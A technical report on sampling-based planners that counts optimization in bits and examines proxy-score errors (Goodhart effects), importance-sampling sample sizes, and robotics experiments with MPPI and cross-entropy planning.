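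Suppose the state starts somewhere in an interval of width 1,000w. With four inputs, the width roughly halves at each step and is close to 2w after about ten steps. With 1,000 inputs, it falls to 3w in a single step. Being within the steady width counts as 9.0 bits with four inputs and 10.0 bits with 1,000, measured against a fixed default spread evenly over the starting interval. Neither figure rises with further steps.

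The default could instead be the same system with no input at all. Its spread doubles at every step, so the controlled state gains one outcome bit per step for any number of inputs above two. After 20 steps, the planner with four inputs has 29 outcome bits and the one with 1,000 inputs has 30. Their choices add up to 40 bits and 199 bits, respectively.

Touchette and Lloyd count bits similarly for a chaotic equation whose errors grow by a factor of 2^λ per step, where λ is now the system's Lyapunov exponent. Dividing the current interval into *a* parts changes the entropy by λ − log₂ *a* bits, so a controller needs at least λ bits per step to keep the entropy from rising.

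Comparing more candidates can make control worse if it takes longer. Kostina and colleagues show that a constant delay doesn't change the smallest number of messages that stabilizes the system, but it makes the errors larger because each disturbance has longer to grow before the controller responds. In the doubling system, a delay of one step makes the steady width twice what it was without the delay, plus w. A planner that took one extra step to compare 1,000 inputs would hold the state within 3.004w, while one that compared four inputs immediately would hold it within 2w.

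The example also depends on the disturbance having a maximum size. With Gaussian noise, an unusually large disturbance will eventually push the state beyond the range that a fixed set of inputs can correct, and the error will then keep doubling. According to Kostina and colleagues, Nair and Evans showed that a fixed scheme fails in this case whatever its data rate. Kostina and colleagues' controller occasionally uses a message to check whether the state is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller searches a rapidly widening range until it finds the state. A planner in the same situation needs to widen its proposal, because drawing more candidates from the old one won't help enough.

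### How much one observed bit can unlock

John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, made a related conjecture that observing k extra bits of information lets a system perform at most k extra bits of optimization. To make this precise, he gave the system a random goal and measured how much someone could learn about the goal from the outcome alone. A system with a lot of control over the outcome can make it match many different goals, so the outcome reveals a lot about which goal the system had.

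His first example fits the conjecture. The outcome is 0 if the action matches a hidden random bit and 1 if it doesn't. Without seeing the hidden bit, the system gets a random outcome whatever it does, so it has zero bits of control. Seeing that one bit gives it one bit of control.

With help from a commenter, Wentworth then found a counterexample. A channel carries a million-bit message only if the sender includes the right 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs zero. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, which averages about a billionth of a bit per attempt, while a sender who has seen it gets about a million bits through. Observing 50 bits has added far more than 50 bits of control, so the conjecture is false.

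A single observed bit can also have a large effect. Suppose the action is a 100-bit number, and the channel accepts either only even numbers or only odd ones. A sender who knows which can convey 99 bits, while one who doesn't loses half of the messages and can convey only about 50. Wentworth came to expect that one observed bit can roughly double the optimization, plus a small amount for cases that start from zero, because a system can always guess the bit and be right half the time. One commenter argued for tripling as a safe upper limit, but nobody in the discussion proved an exact limit.

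Another commenter felt that the password was a cheat because locks are artificial. A reply gave the example of knowing which catalyst to use to make ammonia, a small fact that lets people produce enormous amounts of fertilizer and explosives. The commenter answered that this is knowledge of the world's laws, and that knowledge of its current state might be less powerful. That distinction seems useful for a planner, whose model contains the laws and whose sensors provide the state. But the conjecture was only about what the sensors provide, and the password counts as state.

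Someone also pointed Wentworth to Touchette's work, which he hadn't seen. The password example is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's limit of one extra bit per observed bit, because their later paper defines ΔH_open as a maximum over every possible starting distribution. Suppose a file holds a million random bits, and an action can overwrite them only if it includes a 50-bit password. An open-loop controller removes about a billionth of a bit of entropy from the file, and a controller that has seen the password removes a million bits. The maximum covers distributions in which the password is already certain, so ΔH_open is a million bits and the theorem allows a million and fifty. If we calculated ΔH_open from the actual starting distribution, as a quick reading of the original letter might suggest, the inequality would be false.

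The limit of log₂ n bits on a choice among n candidates also holds. Suppose a planner draws 1,000 complete actions, each with a random password and a random message, and uses the true password only to score them. The chance that any of them contains the right password is at most 1,000 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a trillion. If the proposal instead puts the right password into every candidate, any of the 1,000 messages would get through, but the planner can still choose only among them. If it drew them without regard to its goal, the outcome contains at most log₂ 1,000, or 9.97, bits of information about that goal.

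Wentworth's sender gets a million bits through because it composes the message directly. A planner drawing messages at random would need around 2^1,000,000 candidates to find a particular one. Whether the sender sees the password determines how much of an action's content reaches the outcome. The number of samples, n, limits how much of that content comes from selection.

### Losses over a distance

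Wentworth has also argued that bits of optimization cannot increase with distance from the optimizer. He compares an optimizer's output with a reference output, such as a random one, and follows both through the same chain of causes to a distant target. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the two cannot grow at any link.

How many bits are lost depends on how each step changes the error. A push that a planner selects as the strongest of ten standard normal draws carries 2.02 bits. Suppose the system is then left alone, and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the error at each step. If the error also halves at every step, only about 0.001 bits of the push remain after five steps. If it doubles instead, the push grows along with the noise, and its divergence levels off at about 1.4 bits. The instability that uses up one of a controller's bits per step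 therefore also preserves the effects of its past actions, including its mistakes.

The password example shows how to apply this argument to a system that observes its surroundings. To an onlooker who doesn't know the password, the sender's entry looks like a random string, so its divergence from a random guess is zero. Yet the sender gets through every time, while a random guess gets through once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, a difference of 50 bits. These bits seem to appear from nowhere because the onlooker's comparison leaves out the password. Given the password, the sender's entry is certain and a random guess matches it with probability 1/2⁵⁰, so the divergence was already 50 bits when the sender acted. The random-pick baseline avoids this problem by comparing the two planners' choices in the same situation.

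## When the planner's score is a poor guide to the real result

The number of selection bits doesn't depend on whether the planner ranks the candidates correctly. Suppose its model of the slope leaves out a patch of ice. Each time the planner simulates a plan that crosses the ice, it makes the same mistake and scores the plan too high. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates still counts as 8.52 bits of selection, but some of that selection now favors plans that cross the ice.

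### A score that is half right

Suppose scores and true values follow normal distributions with correlation ρ, which is 1 for a perfect score and 0 for a useless one. If we measure both in standard deviations from the mean, a plan's expected true value is ρ times its score. Best-of-n looks only at scores, so the same holds for the winner:

expected true value of the winner = ρ × expected score of the winner.

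With 1,000 candidates, the winner's score averages 3.24, so with ρ = 0.5 its true value averages 1.62. A perfect score would reach 1.62 with about 12 candidates, so the 9.97 bits counted give the same gain as log₂ 12, or 3.6 bits, with a perfect score. A million candidates would raise the true value to 2.43, which a perfect score would reach with about 80, so 19.9 bits are equivalent to 6.3. Gains grow with the square root of the number of bits, so the useful share of the count falls towards ρ², here a quarter, as n grows.

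A correlation of 0.5 arises when the score is the true value plus an independent error with three times the variance. Measured in standard deviations of the true value, the winner's score is 6.48 above average, of which 1.62 is real and 4.86 is error. About one winner in 30 is worse than the average plan. Selection moves the distribution of plans by 8.52 bits but the distribution of true values by only 1.9 bits.

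Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) prove in *ABoN* that the expected best score rises with the number of samples, n, by smaller and smaller steps, for any score distribution with a finite mean. Because this happens whether or not the planner's real results improve, a rising score isn't evidence that they are improving.

### Why the largest errors matter most

When the score's errors are normally distributed, extra candidates always help a little, but other kinds of error can cancel the benefit completely. The table gives the expected true value of the highest-scoring plan, in standard deviations, when true values are normally distributed. In the last two columns, the score is exact for 999 plans in 1,000, and a bug in the model adds a large amount to the scores of the rest, whatever their true value. That amount is always 100 in one column and varies enormously in the other (a Pareto distribution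 with exponent 2 and a minimum of 1,000).

| Candidates (n) | Perfect score | Normal errors, ρ = 0.5 | Rare errors, all equal | Rare errors, sizes vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

With ten candidates the bug hardly matters, because the batch rarely contains an affected plan. With 10,000 candidates about ten plans are affected, and the planner almost always picks one of them. If the bug adds the same amount to all ten scores, the planner picks the one with the highest true value. If the amounts vary, it picks the one with the largest error, so a planner with 10,000 candidates has 11.85 selection bits but ends up with a plan of average true value. In that case the best number of candidates is about 130.

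Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general results of this kind. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The score is the true value V plus an error X, and the two are independent. One theorem gives conditions under which the average of V, among draws whose score exceeds a threshold t, returns to its unselected average as t grows:

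- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high level about twice as often as a single error does. A very large sum then usually comes from one huge error, not from two moderate ones.
- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter. For some p > 1, tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) must go to zero.

The companion theorem covers light-tailed errors, for which P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. With such errors, if V has a finite mean and no upper limit, its average among draws above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. Normal and bounded errors are both light-tailed in this sense, which is why the two middle columns of the table eventually rise.

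Both theorems concern a threshold, but a short argument, original to this report, extends them to best-of-n when scores don't tie. Given the second-highest score in a batch, the winner is a draw that scored above it. The second-highest score therefore acts as the threshold, and it rises without limit as n grows.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post that grew into the paper, explains the difference by the most likely way for a plan to get a high score. With normal distributions, a high score is more likely to come from a moderately good plan with a moderately lucky error than from an extreme of either. With heavy tails, a high score usually comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error, whichever has the heavier tail.

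Commenters objected that errors are seldom independent of value, since a proxy tends to fail in particular kinds of situation. One commenter gave a counterexample. True values are standard normal, and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2, but only for plans whose value lies between −1 and 1. All other plans get exact scores. If every plan had such errors, the winner's true value would grow without limit. Removing the errors from the best plans keeps it from ever rising much, because only mediocre plans now benefit from large overestimates. (The commenter put the limit at 0. It should be 1, because the plans near the top of the error-prone range need the least luck.)

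An error that is independent of a plan's true value can cancel all the benefit of selection, but it can't make the winner worse than a random pick on average, because a higher true value always improves a plan's chance of winning. If the planner's model overrates dangerous plans, the error isn't independent, and the winner can be worse than a random pick on average.

### A limit based on average error

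In practice, people usually know the average error of a score better than its tails. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from that average. Their setting is a language model that draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward, but a planner making one choice from one state fits the same mathematics. They assume that:

- true and estimated rewards lie between 0 and R;
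- the mean squared error of the estimates is ε² over answers drawn from the unselected model;
- the unselected model covers good answers reasonably well. C is the average, under a good comparison policy, of how many times likelier that policy makes an answer than the unselected model does.

If N is at least about C·log(R/ε²), the expected shortfall from the comparison policy is at most a constant times

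R·C·log(R/ε²)/N + √(N·ε²).

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises because choosing among N draws can make an answer more likely, by at most a factor of N (the log n limit), so the mean squared error can rise from ε² to at most N·ε². For rewards between 0 and 1 and a typical error of 0.01, the second term is 0.1 with 100 draws, 0.32 with 1,000, and 1 with 10,000, which is the whole range of the reward.

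Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall grows like √(N·ε²), apart from logarithmic factors. If all the error is concentrated on one plan in N, that plan can have an error of √N·ε without changing the average, and a batch of N contains such a plan 63% of the time. A small average error on typical plans is therefore only weak evidence that the winning plan's score is accurate.

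The best number of draws, N, grows roughly as ε^(−2/3), where ε is the score's error, so cutting the error to a thousandth makes the best N about a hundred times larger. Even with the best N, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves ε. The proposed remedy accepts each draw with a probability proportional to how far its estimated reward exceeds a cut-off, so that extra draws stop making the selection stricter.

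This is consistent with the normal case, where more draws always help. Huang and colleagues' bound must hold for every error pattern with the same average, including the most harmful. Only an experiment can show which case applies to a particular planner.

### More search with a learned model

The clearest evidence comes from planners whose models are neural networks trained to predict the future from camera images. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran the cross-entropy method with 300 candidates per round and refitted the proposal to the best 30. After every round, they executed the current plan from the start, without re-planning, to see whether it worked.

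On a task called Wall, in which an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, the plan succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds. Success fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the model's predicted results kept improving. If we count each round as a one-in-ten selection, the count rose from 37 bits to 100 and then 199 as the plans got worse. Success fell less on two other tasks between the best round and the thirtieth, from 68% to 64% for moving a cube with a robot arm and from 80% to 77% for another navigation task.

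Tian and colleagues also tripled the number of candidates to 900 per round, keeping 30 rounds, and found no significant gain. Success went from 39% to 45% on Wall, from 64% to 59% with the cube, and from 77% to 76% on the other navigation task. The clear losses came in the experiments that added rounds.

The failures on Wall were traced to model error. The training data recorded only half the distance that the agent moved, so the model underestimated the effect of each action and the planner chose actions that were too large. Retraining the model on corrected positions raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 82%, while the same retraining on the original positions barely helped. In a separate test, 50 candidates from a single round were executed to compare predicted costs with real ones. On average, 85% of a predicted difference between two candidates was real at round 10, but only 44%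 was by round 20. The correlation between score and value can therefore fall even when the model stays the same, as selection moves the proposal towards plans that the model gets wrong.

The effect isn't universal. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 0% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in six of them it failed on at most 8%.

*How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested planners that do re-plan, comparing a full budget of 9,000 scored sequences per planning session with smaller budgets chosen on separate episodes. For 14 of 16 model–task pairs, the success rate with the smaller budget was at most two percentage points lower. When controlling a two-jointed arm, a planner called INTACT succeeded in 85% of episodes with 9,000 sequences and in all of them with 300. All five planners tested on the cube task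 also did two to five points better with less search, though with 100 episodes each, these differences could be chance.

The INTACT result is too large for that. Model error could explain it, but INTACT also starts from a learned guess at good actions, and 30 rounds of refinement may move the planner away from that guess. Li and colleagues tested neither explanation. For planners using the cross-entropy method, they varied the number of rounds but kept 300 candidates in each round.

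The closest test of n itself involves language-model agents in text-based worlds. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) varied the number of candidate actions that an agent imagines at each step. Going from one candidate to eight raised first-attempt success by 5.3 percentage points on household tasks and 3.4 on science tasks. Going from eight to 16 lowered first-attempt success on the science tasks but raised success within five attempts from 60.0% to 68.9%. This mixed result doesn't establish that model error caused the drop.

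A plateau in performance is, by itself, even weaker evidence that the score is a poor guide. *DiSProD* (2023) reports environments in which extra samples did not change the performance of shooting planners, but a planner whose score perfectly predicted the real result would also level off once its candidates were good enough.

### What re-planning can correct

Re-planning replaces a predicted state with an observed one. Suppose the robot is a metre from its target and each push moves it only 80% as far as the model predicts. It stops 20 centimetres short, observes this, plans again and stops 4 centimetres short. The model is as wrong as before, but each new plan removes most of the remaining error in position. *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018) uses best-of-n with a learned model and re-plans at every step to keep prediction errors from accumulating.

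On Wall, the first plan solved 54% of problems, and a second plan raised this to 88%. These results use the benchmark's own re-planning rules, which stop each search after ten rounds.

Observing the state doesn't correct a faulty rule for scoring it. Suppose each action has a usefulness and an amount of motor heating, both standard normal and independent, and a faulty score adds 1.73 times the heating to the usefulness. The score then has a correlation of 0.5 with usefulness. The best-scoring of 1,000 actions gains 1.62 in usefulness and 2.81 in heating. After 20 such steps, the robot has gained 32 units of usefulness and 56 units of heat, whereas random picks would typically leave the heat within about 4.5 units of its average. A perfect thermometer wouldn't help, because the score rises with heat. If the score's errors were unrelated from one step to the next, no side effect would build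 up in this way.

Re-planning can even make a bias worse, because a plan carried over from one step to the next preserves selection for the model's errors as well as useful selection. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, found that planners exploited errors in a learned model of a running robot with many joints, but not in a learned model of a pole balanced on a cart. They point out that a planner that starts each search from its last plan effectively searches longer for each action it executes, so it has more opportunity to find the model's errors.

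## How many candidates a task needs, in theory and in running planners

If a share q of the proposal's draws would work, a planner needs about 1/q candidates to find one of them, or 3/q for a 95% chance. For a 95% chance of succeeding at all 3,000 choices in a minute, a humanoid's planner needs about 11/q candidates per choice. Going from 1/q to 11/q adds only 3.5 bits, so this reliability takes little extra optimization. A small q can require many more bits, and q depends on the proposal, the length of the plan and how quickly the robot's errors grow.

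### Moving from one distribution to another

The 1/q rule assumes a sharp line between good plans and bad ones. MPPI instead aims for a target distribution in which every plan is possible but better ones are more likely. It estimates the average plan under that target by importance sampling, which draws plans from the proposal and weights each by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that an accurate estimate generally takes about exp(D) draws, where D is the KL divergence of the target from the proposal in nats.

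A typical plan from the target is about e^D times as likely under the target as under the proposal, so its weight is around e^D. Until the batch is large enough to contain such plans, the estimate depends on plans that the target seldom produces. If the target is the proposal restricted to a set of probability q, as when a planner draws candidates until one passes a threshold, e^D is again 1/q.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also use coin tosses as an example. Suppose the proposal tosses 20 fair coins and the target is 20 coins that each land heads 90% of the time. The divergence is 7.36 nats, so the estimate takes about 1,600 draws. The older method, based on the variance of the estimate, gives about 20,000. Both figures are approximate. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the theorems are more precise than the round figure of exp(D) because they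 include how much the logarithm of the weight varies. In the coin example, that logarithm has a standard deviation of 2.9 nats, so the figure of 1,600 could be wrong by a factor of about 20 in either direction.

### Long plans for an unstable robot

A long plan is hard to draw at random when the robot is unstable, because a small random error in an early action keeps growing until the end of the plan. Pan, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Feedback Sampling for Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control*, calculated how quickly the number of candidates grows with the horizon. They assume that:

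- the system is linear, and a matrix A multiplies the state at each step;
- there are as many independent inputs as state variables;
- the cost is quadratic;
- the proposal adds independent normal noise to every action of the best possible plan.

By the theorem, the number of candidates needed for one good plan grows as ‖A‖^(2H−2), where H is the horizon in steps and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply an error. Each extra step therefore adds 2·log₂‖A‖ bits. If errors grow by at most 10% per step, ‖A‖^(2H−2) comes to 13.5 bits for 50 steps and 27.2 bits for 100. The proof considers only the best-scoring candidate, so it applies directly to best-of-n.

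The exponent seems to be twice what it should be, because the proof squares the norm of the cost matrix where the norm itself belongs. With that corrected, each step requires log₂‖A‖ bits, and the factors are 6.7 and 13.6 bits. The argument also covers only the direction in which errors grow fastest. A candidate has to be good in every other direction too, so the result is a minimum.

A system with one variable makes the correction easy to check. Suppose the error starts at zero and grows by 10% per step, each action adds standard normal noise, and a good plan is one that ends with an error below 1. An original calculation gives the number of candidates for a 95% chance of at least one good plan:

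| Horizon (steps) | Fixed action sequences | Sequences with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 3 |
| 50 | 960 | 3 |
| 100 | 113,000 | 3 |

Going from 50 steps to 100 multiplies the value in the first column by about 118, which is 6.9 bits, or 0.14 bits per step. This is log₂ 1.1, the rate the data-rate theorem requires to stabilize this system.

In the last column, each simulated action first cancels the current error and then adds its own noise. Only the noise from the final step remains, so the horizon makes no difference. A candidate is still a list of actions, but later actions now compensate for earlier ones. Pan and colleagues show that, for a linear system with quadratic cost, drawing plans with the right feedback gives the same distribution as drawing whole sequences from the best correlated normal distribution. Independent noise produces these correlations only by chance.

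They also prove that the number of candidates needed no longer grows with the horizon under this proposal, which is again centred on the best plan and has a fixed total volume of noise. About half of its draws cost less than the average draw, so eight candidates are more than enough for a 95% chance of at least one such draw.

But this theorem uses an easier target, because it allows the total cost to grow in proportion to the horizon, whereas the theorem for independent noise requires it to shrink towards zero. If there is one command per step and a good plan must have half the cost of the average draw, then by the theorem's cost distribution even the feedback proposal takes about 840 draws on average for 50 steps and 144,000 for 100. Feedback removes the growth that comes from instability, but a longer plan still has more random numbers that must all be small. The planner could use less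 noise, but this is a good idea only if the centre of the proposal is already close to the best plan.

### Feedback in simulated and real robots

Pan and colleagues tested a hybrid planner that drew eight of its 32 candidates with feedback and the other 24 with independent noise. The feedback came from iLQR, a planner that uses derivatives, except in the table's last two tasks, where it came from a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives average costs, where lower is better.

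| Task | Feedback controller alone | MPPI | Feedback in every candidate | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a two-link pendulum | 104.55 | 117.16 | 122.12 | 76.38 |
| Flying a quadrotor through gates | 8.44 | 13.36 | 8.78 | 7.99 |
| Walking a quadruped over a hill | 3.39 | 2.79 | 2.68 | 2.51 |
| Turning an object in a robot hand | 16.86 | 12.22 | 9.27 | 6.50 |
| Moving a box with a humanoid | 1.72 | 1.55 | 2.00 | 1.06 |
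| Humanoid running | −12.34 | −12.50 | −10.07 | −15.65 |
| Humanoid standing up | −24.76 | −27.75 | −21.14 | −29.41 |

The hybrid did best on every task, although its lead over iLQR on the quadrotor task is about the size of the spread between runs. Using feedback in every candidate was worse than plain MPPI on four of the seven tasks. On the last two it was also worse than the trained network on its own. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the added noise, which destabilized the network's behaviour, and to the network's strong feedback, which prevented the planner from exploring alternatives.

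These results show that some proposals are much better than others for the same small n. They don't show how many extra candidates MPPI would have needed to catch up; measuring that would require runs with larger batches.

MPPI couldn't keep a real humanoid stable as it walked across a room. The hybrid planner followed the path with an average error of 0.70 metres (standard deviation 0.66), compared with 0.93 metres (standard deviation 1.00) for iLQR. Pan and colleagues call the improvement marginal and blame the motion-capture system, whose delays and limited accuracy gave the planner a poor estimate of when the feet touched the ground.

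### When the planner averages its candidates

Best-of-n needs only one good candidate, but MPPI has to estimate an average, which takes more than one good draw. If the target is a set of probability q, estimating its probability to within about 10% takes around 100 draws that land in the set, or 100/q draws in total.

Averaging has an advantage too, because it reduces noise. The single best candidate keeps all of its random noise, including noise in commands that hardly affected its score, while an equal average of 100 candidates keeps only a tenth as much. But as n grows, MPPI only gets closer to a fixed average plan, which is generally not the best plan. Honda warns that if the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, the average may run straight into it.

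Yoon, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Complexity of Path Integral Methods for Trajectory Optimization*, gave an early bound on the number of candidates. One part of it concerns the weighted average of the noise in a single command. The chance of an error larger than ε standard deviations is at most

2.41·e^(2S/λ)/(nε²),

where S is the average cost of a random candidate and λ is the temperature. For an error of 0.1 and a risk of 5%, this gives about 36,000 candidates if S equals λ and 1.9 million if S is three times λ. A controller that Yoon and colleagues cite as an example ran at 60 Hz with only 2,500 candidates, each 150 steps long. They suggest stabilizing the robot with an inner feedback loop, which lowers the average cost of random candidates and therefore the number required.

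Lei, Nešić and Pu (2026), in *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI*, replaced the average cost with a direct measure of how badly the proposal matches the target. Let u_max be the largest allowed command and m the number of commands per step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the plan from n candidates differs from the plan that infinitely many would give by at most

4·u_max·√(mH/(nδ))·√(1 + χ²).

Here χ² is another divergence between the two distributions, the average of (probability ratio − 1)² under the proposal. The error falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many candidates, or two more bits. If the target is the proposal shifted by three standard deviations, the mismatch factor 1 + χ² is about 8,100, while exp(D) is only 90. In general 1 + χ² is at least exp(D), so such a bound requires more candidates than the threshold in Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem.

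Lowering the temperature brings MPPI's average closer to the best plan, but also concentrates the target on fewer plans and increases the mismatch. Lei and colleagues tested both effects on a simulated four-joint arm that had to reach through a narrow passage. Its plans had five steps of 0.79 seconds each. They compared two narrow proposals, one centred on the best plan they could find offline and the other on zero torque.

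At a fixed temperature, they varied n from 500 to 50,000, with 24 repetitions per setting. The error fell roughly as 1/√n for both proposals, or by about 29% each time n doubled. The well-centred proposal had the smaller error throughout. This error measures the distance from MPPI's own infinite-sample plan, so it doesn't show how much better the arm performed. In a separate test of the whole control loop, with 5,000 candidates per step and 200 runs for each proposal, the arm's tip approached the target and stayed close to it.

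The bound is conservative here. With 5,000 candidates, a 5% risk and a perfectly matched proposal, it allows an error of 0.11 in the 20-number plan, whereas a plain average of 5,000 draws would typically have an error of 0.0006 because the proposal's noise is so small.

Lei and colleagues also prove a guarantee for repeated planning. It covers any bounded set of starting states, any small region around the goal and any acceptable risk of failure. With a long enough horizon, a low enough temperature and then enough candidates, the system enters the region at least once within a fixed time with the required probability. The system isn't guaranteed to stay there forever, because each new batch of candidates has some chance of being poor. The proof also assumes an exact model without disturbances and a unique best plan in every state, so it doesn't cover cases such as an obstacle with equally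 good routes on both sides.

An engineer can't use these results to calculate n for a new robot, because the mismatch factor depends on the target distribution, which the planner is trying to find. Honda concludes that estimating the required number beforehand is still an open problem in general, because the temperature, the proposal and the shape of the cost all interact. He advises using as many samples as the computer allows, or monitoring the effective sample size and adjusting n while the planner runs. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted candidates that would carry as much information as the unequally weighted ones. It can mislead, because a batch that missed every good plan may still have nearly equal weights.

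### More candidates or faster planning

A larger batch also takes longer to simulate. *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) reports 166 milliseconds per step for 100 candidates on one processor core. That allows six plans per second, and doubling the batch without parallel computing would reduce the rate to about three.

On a graphics processor, the number of simulations can grow much faster than the planning time until the processor is nearly full. On the pushing task, Dierking and colleagues' software ran 256 simulations in 34 milliseconds and could run about 14,000 in 100 milliseconds, which is about 55 times as many in three times the time. Beyond that point, the number of candidates grew only about as fast as the planning time.

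Dierking and colleagues then compared three planning rates for the same pushing task in simulation. The total number of candidates per second was almost the same for each:

| Plans per second | Candidates per plan | Candidates per second | log₂ n per plan | log₂ n per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75,000 | 150,000 | 16.2 | 32 |
| 5 | 28,000 | 140,000 | 14.8 | 74 |
| 10 | 13,500 | 135,000 | 13.7 | 137 |

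Tracking was worse at the lower planning rates. Going from ten plans per second to two gave each choice 2.5 more bits, but the robot then had to follow an increasingly outdated plan for half a second. The slower planner also produced less than a quarter as many bits per second, but bits per second is a poor guide by itself. For a fixed number of candidates per second, it is highest with only two or three candidates per plan, yet in these simulations even 20 plans per second brought no measurable benefit over ten.

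The same trade-off appears in predictive sampling. Howell and colleagues say that faster computation improves predictive control because the planner can complete more rounds of improvement in the same time. If the processor is already busy, doubling their ten candidates would add one bit to each round but halve the number of rounds.

On the real robot, the planners did better with fewer candidates when they used the saved computation to score each one more reliably. The robot's camera sometimes lost sight of the block. Over 20 trials per condition, predictive sampling followed the moving target more closely with 600 candidates, each tested from 16 guesses about the block's position, than with 9,600 candidates (four more doublings of n), each tested from one guess. The cross-entropy method also had a smaller position error with 600 candidates.

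When a robot had to balance a rolling ball on a plate, the simulator started the ball in a slightly inconsistent rolling state, so the planner reacted too late. Running 12 extra simulation steps before scoring began let the robot keep the ball on a circular path for two minutes, with 1,200 candidates and 20 plans per second. Without those steps, the planner had time for more candidates and about 40 plans per second, but the robot couldn't track the target stably.

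In a third task the robot struck a puck and could not correct the puck's path afterwards. Replacing 4,000 candidates under one assumed friction value with 400 candidates under ten values helped only slightly. Accuracy improved much more when the planner compared each shot with its predictions and narrowed the range of friction values.

These comparisons change the planning rate or the quality of the scores along with n, so they don't isolate the gain from doubling n. They do show that when a controller already samples thousands of candidates, computing time can be more useful elsewhere than in adding another bit of selection.

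### What a better proposal is worth

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that the required sample size can be met either by drawing more samples or by reducing the divergence between the target and the proposal. Removing one bit of divergence halves the number of draws needed.

Chatterjee and Diaconis's example of a rare event shows how large the saving can be. The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is about 1.5 in 10¹⁷, so finding such a result by tossing takes 56 bits of search. If the proposal uses coins that land heads 90% of the time, more than half of its draws succeed, and their theorem gives about five draws for estimating the original probability. (Their 2015 text prints 10⁴⁵ and 10²⁸ draws for the two methods, but direct calculation gives the much smaller figures.)

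In robotics the savings are more modest. Pinneri and colleagues saved between 1.4 and 4.5 bits' worth of samples. The placement of samples also matters. The 2025 work on deterministic samples replaced random candidates with carefully spaced ones on two standard tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging up a pole on a cart. Performance improved most when there were few samples. *Smooth Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2026) describes how the planner avoided trying the same pattern every time by using different subsets of a larger stored set or rotating the samples randomly.

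A narrow proposal saves draws only if it is in the right place. Honda illustrates this with four normal proposals for a single action, centred at 0 or at −3 and with a standard deviation of 1 or 0.25. If the best action is 0 and the planner must come within 0.1 of it, the average number of draws is:

| Centre of the proposal | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| On the best action | 13 | 3 |
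| Three units away | 1,100 | 5 × 10³⁰ |

Narrowing the proposal saves two bits when its centre is right and adds about 92 when it is wrong. This is a good reason to mix two proposals, as Pan and colleagues' hybrid planner does. It draws a quarter of its candidates from the feedback proposal and the rest from the broad one. It therefore needs at most four times as many draws as feedback alone, or two more bits, and at most a third more draws than the broad proposal alone, or 0.4 more bits. On a task where feedback removes 10 bits of search, giving up at most two of them is worthwhile to guard against the feedback being wrong.
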